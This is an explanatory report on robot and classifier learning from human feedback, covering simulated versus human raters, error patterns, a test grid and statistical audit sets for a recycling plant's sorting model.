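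The label is not a reward, because operators make mistakes and the policy often acts well. TIDE uses only one judgement, the operator's confirmation that the task succeeded, and never trains on unconfirmed attempts. This makes it a form of supervised learning, although it faces the same problem of changing a model that is in use.

In the screwdriver task, operators controlled the robot for only 3.7% of the recorded time. TIDE gives human and policy sequences equal weight in the new data so that the few human sequences still influence training. It saves a new version of the policy after every five successful attempts, and the robot switches to it before the next attempt.

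Gu and colleagues tested the source labels on the screwdriver task, giving each version of the system 20 attempts without operator help. On average, the robot completed 80.0% of the task's stages with TIDE, 65.0% without the labels, and 67.5% when it learned only from the new human sequences. Both kinds of action therefore seem useful, but the test covered only one task and one training session per version.

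For a live system, the most important comparison is with a robot whose policy stayed fixed during data collection and was updated afterwards with the same amount of training. Out of 20 attempts per task, TIDE completed the same number as this robot on the screwdriver task, one more on each towel task and two more on the chain task. Gu and colleagues call the final performance comparable. TIDE's advantage was that improved versions of the policy became available during the session, which took less than an hour.

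The experiments did not test whether the robot kept its older skills over the long term. Until someone does, a plant that can wait an hour has good reason to collect the data first, train a separate copy of the model, and test that copy before the arm uses it.

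## Testing the loop before and after release

Developers usually test methods like BiTTA and FETA with a simulated rater, because a program can repeat an experiment hundreds of times and people can't. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback, 13 of which used simulated raters. These raters all took their answers from known facts about the task or from a fully trained agent, and most answered immediately and without mistakes. A plant that tests its sorting system with such a rater will probably overestimate how well the system will work with human raters.

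### How much a perfect rater overstates

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared synthetic and human feedback on a simulated two-legged robot. The robot learned to stand, walk and run from 1,000 choices between two video clips, spread over ten rounds. In one version, a program chose the clip with the higher true reward. In the other, 50 crowd workers voted on each pair and the majority decided. The scores below are fractions of what the robot earned when it learned directly from the true reward.

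| Task | People, up to the last round | Program, up to the last round | People, afterwards | Program, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The two kinds of feedback gave almost the same results until the last round, when the robots trained with the program's feedback did better. A short test would have missed this gap. Right after the first round, the robots trained with people's feedback had done better (0.87 against 0.69 for walking). Metcalf and colleagues think people did well early on because they could call a tie between two hopeless clips, and less well later because good clips are hard to tell apart.

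Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which uses the same reward that the program consulted. A robot trained by people loses points if they wanted something slightly different. The robot that people taught to walk, for example, actually runs. But the gap could be wider at the plant, because the majority vote of 50 people is much more consistent than the feedback of one worker at the end of a shift.

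*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reported a smaller difference in an earlier comparison on seven Atari games. On most games, human feedback did about as well as the same amount of simulated feedback or slightly worse, and it often did about as well as simulated feedback that had 40% fewer labels. The suggested causes were mistakes, inconsistency between people, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. Flipping a simulated rater's answers at random reproduces only the mistakes.

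### Building in human faults

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, published a benchmark of deliberately imperfect raters. One of them compares two clips with true rewards R₁ and R₂ and prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(R₁ − R₂)))

With β = 1, the simulated rater picks the better clip 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, but only 52% of the time if they differ by 0.1. Other versions flip 10% of their answers, skip pairs in which neither clip is good, or call a tie when the rewards are close. A short-sighted version gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so an action ten steps before the last one counts 35% as much.

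The two learning methods in the B-Pref benchmark coped fairly well with ties and skipped questions, and on a four-legged walking task they even did better with these than with perfect answers. Both often did badly when answers were wrong. However, B-Pref tests one fault at a time, and its agents receive readings from the robot's own body instead of camera images.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* adapts these faults to good-or-bad labels and picks one at random for each label, which changes 16% or 28% of the labels. It also simulates 30 users with different standards. Each user weighs three qualities, such as posture, gait and energy use, and calls a clip good if the weighted score is above 0.5. Suppose a clip scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 on these. A user with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives it 0.78 and calls it good, while a user with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 gives it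 0.29 and calls it bad, though neither has made a mistake. The researchers leave tests with real people to future work.

The pattern of errors can matter more than their number. Li and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with RIME, the method that filters suspicious answers, and made 40% of the answers wrong. The robot earned 309 points when the errors were random, but only 2 when they fell on the comparisons where the reward model was most uncertain. Other patterns can make errors less harmful. In a pole-balancing task, an agent learned even though a small vision-language model got 46% of its comparisons wrong, but it failed to learn when errors at the same rate were random. Most of the model's mistakes were about nearly identical pictures, where a wrong choice does little damage.

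Huang and colleagues studied the faults in real people's feedback by asking 22 people to press "good" or "bad" as a robot arm tried to put a cup over a small ball-shaped robot. About half gave no feedback on some actions, and nobody responded instantly. Most were more lenient than a perfect rater. One participant tolerated failed catches at first, then became stricter to push the robot to improve. Afterwards, the participants adjusted a simulated rater to behave as they thought they had. Their settings for delay, strictness and accuracy had no significant correlation with their recorded behaviour, so a plant should measure how its workers give feedback instead of asking them.

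Two of the study's formulas need care if a plant reuses them:

accuracy = actions that received correct feedback / all actions

delay = time of the response − start of the latest action

The accuracy formula counts a missing answer as a failure. If a worker answers 80% of questions and gets 90% of those right, the accuracy is 72%. A simulator that skips 20% of questions and gets 28% of the rest wrong would count the missing answers twice, because only 10% of the answers given were wrong. The delay formula assumes that people always respond to the latest action. That was reasonable for an arm that took 1.2 seconds per movement, but a new item passes on the belt about every 0.94 seconds. A worker who took 2.3 seconds to respond would appear to have taken less than half a second, measured from the latest item.

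### A simulated worker for the sorting line

The plant can build its own simulated workers from a pilot in which several people judge a few hundred items of known material under normal working conditions. Some items should come round twice, and several workers should judge the same ones. The simulator then handles each question as follows:

1. It picks one of the workers from the pilot, along with that worker's rule for disputed items such as pots in cardboard sleeves.
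2. It finds a pilot record of that worker judging a similar case, for example a steel can under glare with the label "aluminium".
3. It copies the whole record: whether the worker answered, whether the answer was wrong, and how long it took.
4. It delivers the answer after that delay, when the model may already have changed.

Copying whole records keeps related faults together. Answers about cans under glare are probably slow, often missing and often wrong. If the simulator drew the delay and the error separately from plant-wide averages, it would spread these problems evenly over easy and hard items, and the test would be too easy.

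Before using the simulator, the plant should compare its answers with pilot answers that were not used to build it. Simulated workers should agree with one another, and with their own earlier answers, about as often as the real ones do. A good match applies only to the pilot's conditions, because changes such as new lamps may alter the workers' mistakes as well as the model's.

### How FETA's simulated rater compares with people

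Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they checked FETA's simulated rater against people. Three annotators each judged a separate set of 30 questions from the agent, 90 in all.

The annotators' answers matched the program's on 78.9% of the 90 questions. Both called about half of the steps helpful, so random answers would have matched about 50% of the time. With so few questions, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 69% to 86%. That whole range is above 50%, so the program's labels are clearly related to people's judgments of which steps are helpful.

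The study can't show why people and the program disagreed, because no question had two annotators. Two opposite explanations fit the result equally well:

- The program is always right, and each person independently slips 21% of the time. Two people would then agree with each other on about 67% of questions, and a majority of three would agree with the program on about 89%.
- People never slip and all want the same thing, but the program is wrong on 21% of questions. Two people would then always agree with each other, and extra votes would bring them no closer to the program.

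The truth is probably somewhere in between. With only one annotation per question, a careless annotator also can't be distinguished from one who happened to get 30 difficult questions. A second judgement of each question would have helped with both problems, but it would have required another 90 answers.

Human agreement with the program was 78.9%. Both this figure and the lower end of its likely range are well above the 60% accuracy at which FETA still helped in the noise test. This is encouraging, but the noise test gave every answer the same chance of being wrong. People probably disagree with the program about particular kinds of step, such as a detour that leads to a better view, and such systematic errors can do much more damage than random ones. Agreement with the program also isn't the same as accuracy. Training an agent on the annotators' answers would be a more direct test.

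### A test grid

Huang and colleagues also varied one fault at a time when they tested a learning agent, but workers on a sorting line will be wrong, late and inconsistent all at once. The plant can test combinations by replaying a recording of the belt under every mixture of these levels:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% |
| Labelling delay | None, 1 hour (60 batches), 8 hours (480 batches) |
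| Workers who use a different rule for disputed items | None, one in five, half |

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that a 10% label error rate can significantly harm learning and that human labellers disagree about 25% of the time. If that disagreement came only from independent slips, each person would mislabel about 15% of the time, so test levels of 10% and 20% cover the likely range. The simulator should raise or lower the pilot's error rates to reach each level while keeping their pattern. The recording must be much longer than the longest delay and include a change of conditions, such as new lamps.

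The plant should compare four systems on the same recording:

- the released model with no adaptation
- self-training alone
- reinforcement learning from the judgements, with self-training
- ordinary supervised training on the same judgements, with the same self-training

Self-training alone matters because it accounted for most of BiTTA's improvement without any human help. The supervised version can use the complementary loss for "wrong" answers, and it should get as many updates and as much tuning as the reinforcement-learning version. If the supervised version does equally well, the plant does not need reinforcement learning.

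The grid has 36 combinations. With five random orders of the batches, the two systems that use judgements need 360 runs in total, and the other two need ten. At the 4.2 seconds per batch that Lee and colleagues measured for BiTTA, one run through a two-day recording takes about 3.4 hours, so ten machines could finish all 370 runs in a little over five days.

A simple ratio shows how much of the benefit of feedback survives the workers' faults:

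benefit kept = (accuracy with faulty feedback − accuracy with self-training alone) / (accuracy with perfect feedback − accuracy with self-training alone)

If self-training alone reaches 82%, perfect feedback 87% and faulty feedback 84%, the plant keeps 40% of the benefit of perfect feedback. A negative result means the workers' answers are making the model worse than self-training alone would.

Average accuracy can hide serious failures. If accuracy drops from 92% to 60% for two hours after the lamps are changed, the average for the day is still 89.3%. If glass makes up 3% of the items and the model stops recognising it, overall accuracy falls by at most three points. The results should include accuracy for each hour and each material.

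When a system passes, real workers should try it before it controls anything. Their judgements can update a copy of the model that runs alongside the live one but doesn't direct the arm.

### The audit set

The audit set has to represent everything on the belt, not only the items that workers judge. Suppose the model is right about 50% of the three least certain items in each batch and 92% of the other 61. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but an audit of only the judged items would estimate it at 50%. That audit would also miss confident mistakes, because a rule based on uncertainty rarely sends them to workers. The program should choose audit items at random, before the model classifies them, and spread them over all shifts.

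The people who label these items shouldn't see the model's prediction or the workers' answers. If neither a magnet nor the buyer can settle the label, two people can label each item separately and a third can resolve disagreements. The program must also keep audit images out of self-training, which would otherwise use them even though no worker has judged them.

For a random sample of n items and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about

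1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy, this gives:

| Audit items | Margin |
|---|---|
| 40 | ±9.3 points |
| 100 | ±5.9 points |
| 400 | ±2.9 points |
| 1,600 | ±1.5 points |

If measured accuracy on 400 items is 90%, the true accuracy is probably between 87.1% and 92.9%. A comparison between two separate samples of 400 has a wider margin, about 4.2 points, so a drop from 90% one week to 87% the next could be chance.

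Testing two versions of the model on the same 400 images is more precise than testing each on a different set, because only the images that one version gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose there are 20 such images and the new version is right on 14 of them. Its accuracy is then two percentage points higher, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

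Four hundred items across ten materials average only 40 per material, and a rare material might have eight. The plant can check rare materials by sending items of known material down the line and scoring them separately, so they don't distort the overall figure.

The plant needs two audit sets. A fixed set lets it compare versions of the model, but can't reveal problems with lamps that arrived after the photographs were taken. A fresh random sample covers current conditions. If each item takes a minute to label, 400 items take nearly seven hours, so one fresh set a week is realistic. Spread over the week, that is about 57 items a day. The daily margin of error is then nearly eight points, small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect a slow decline.

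### Warning signs after release

The workers' approval cannot replace the audit set, because people tend to assume their feedback has helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent in a small grid world. Most of them then decided whether to keep each update, knowing it could make the agent worse.

Some participants saw the old and new versions of the agent side by side in the scene they had just corrected. When the update was harmful overall, they made the right choice only 42.0% of the time. Others saw the scene in which the two versions' scores differed most, and were right 72.7% of the time. Yet the first group agreed more strongly that the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent. A manager comparing two versions of the sorting model should therefore look at images on which the versions disagree, along with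 the true labels.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Workers approve more labels, but audit accuracy stays flat | Workers accept the displayed label too readily, or the model has learned their mistakes | Pause updates and have someone relabel 100 recently approved items without seeing the earlier answers |
| Answers take longer to arrive | There are too many questions for the staff on duty, or doubtful items are piling up at the laboratory | Ask fewer questions, and stop training on answers older than the longest delay the system passed in the grid |
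| One worker's answers move away from the others' | The worker is tired, has a faulty screen or uses a different rule, or the others have missed a real change | Leave that worker's answers out of updates until a magnet or the buyer settles a sample of the disputed items |
| A class disappears from the predictions | The model has collapsed towards other classes, or the material has stopped arriving | Send known items of that class down the line, and restore the last good version if the model misses them |

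Rising approval can be harmless even when an audit finds no improvement. If accuracy on the three judged items in each batch improves from 50% to 60%, accuracy on the whole belt rises by only about half a percentage point, which an audit of 400 items can't detect. Relabelling the approved items shows whether the workers were right to approve them.

Comparing workers is fair only if the program assigns items to them at random. If three workers share the questions equally, each judges 480 items in an eight-hour shift. For someone who normally rejects 30% of labels, chance alone can move that figure by about four points, so a change of ten points is worth investigating. Dawid-Skene would tend to give less weight to a worker who disagrees with the rest, which would be a mistake if only that worker had noticed a new kind of packaging.

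The plant should check for missing classes over each hour rather than each batch. A material that makes up 1% of items will be absent from about half of all batches by chance, but should appear about 38 times an hour.
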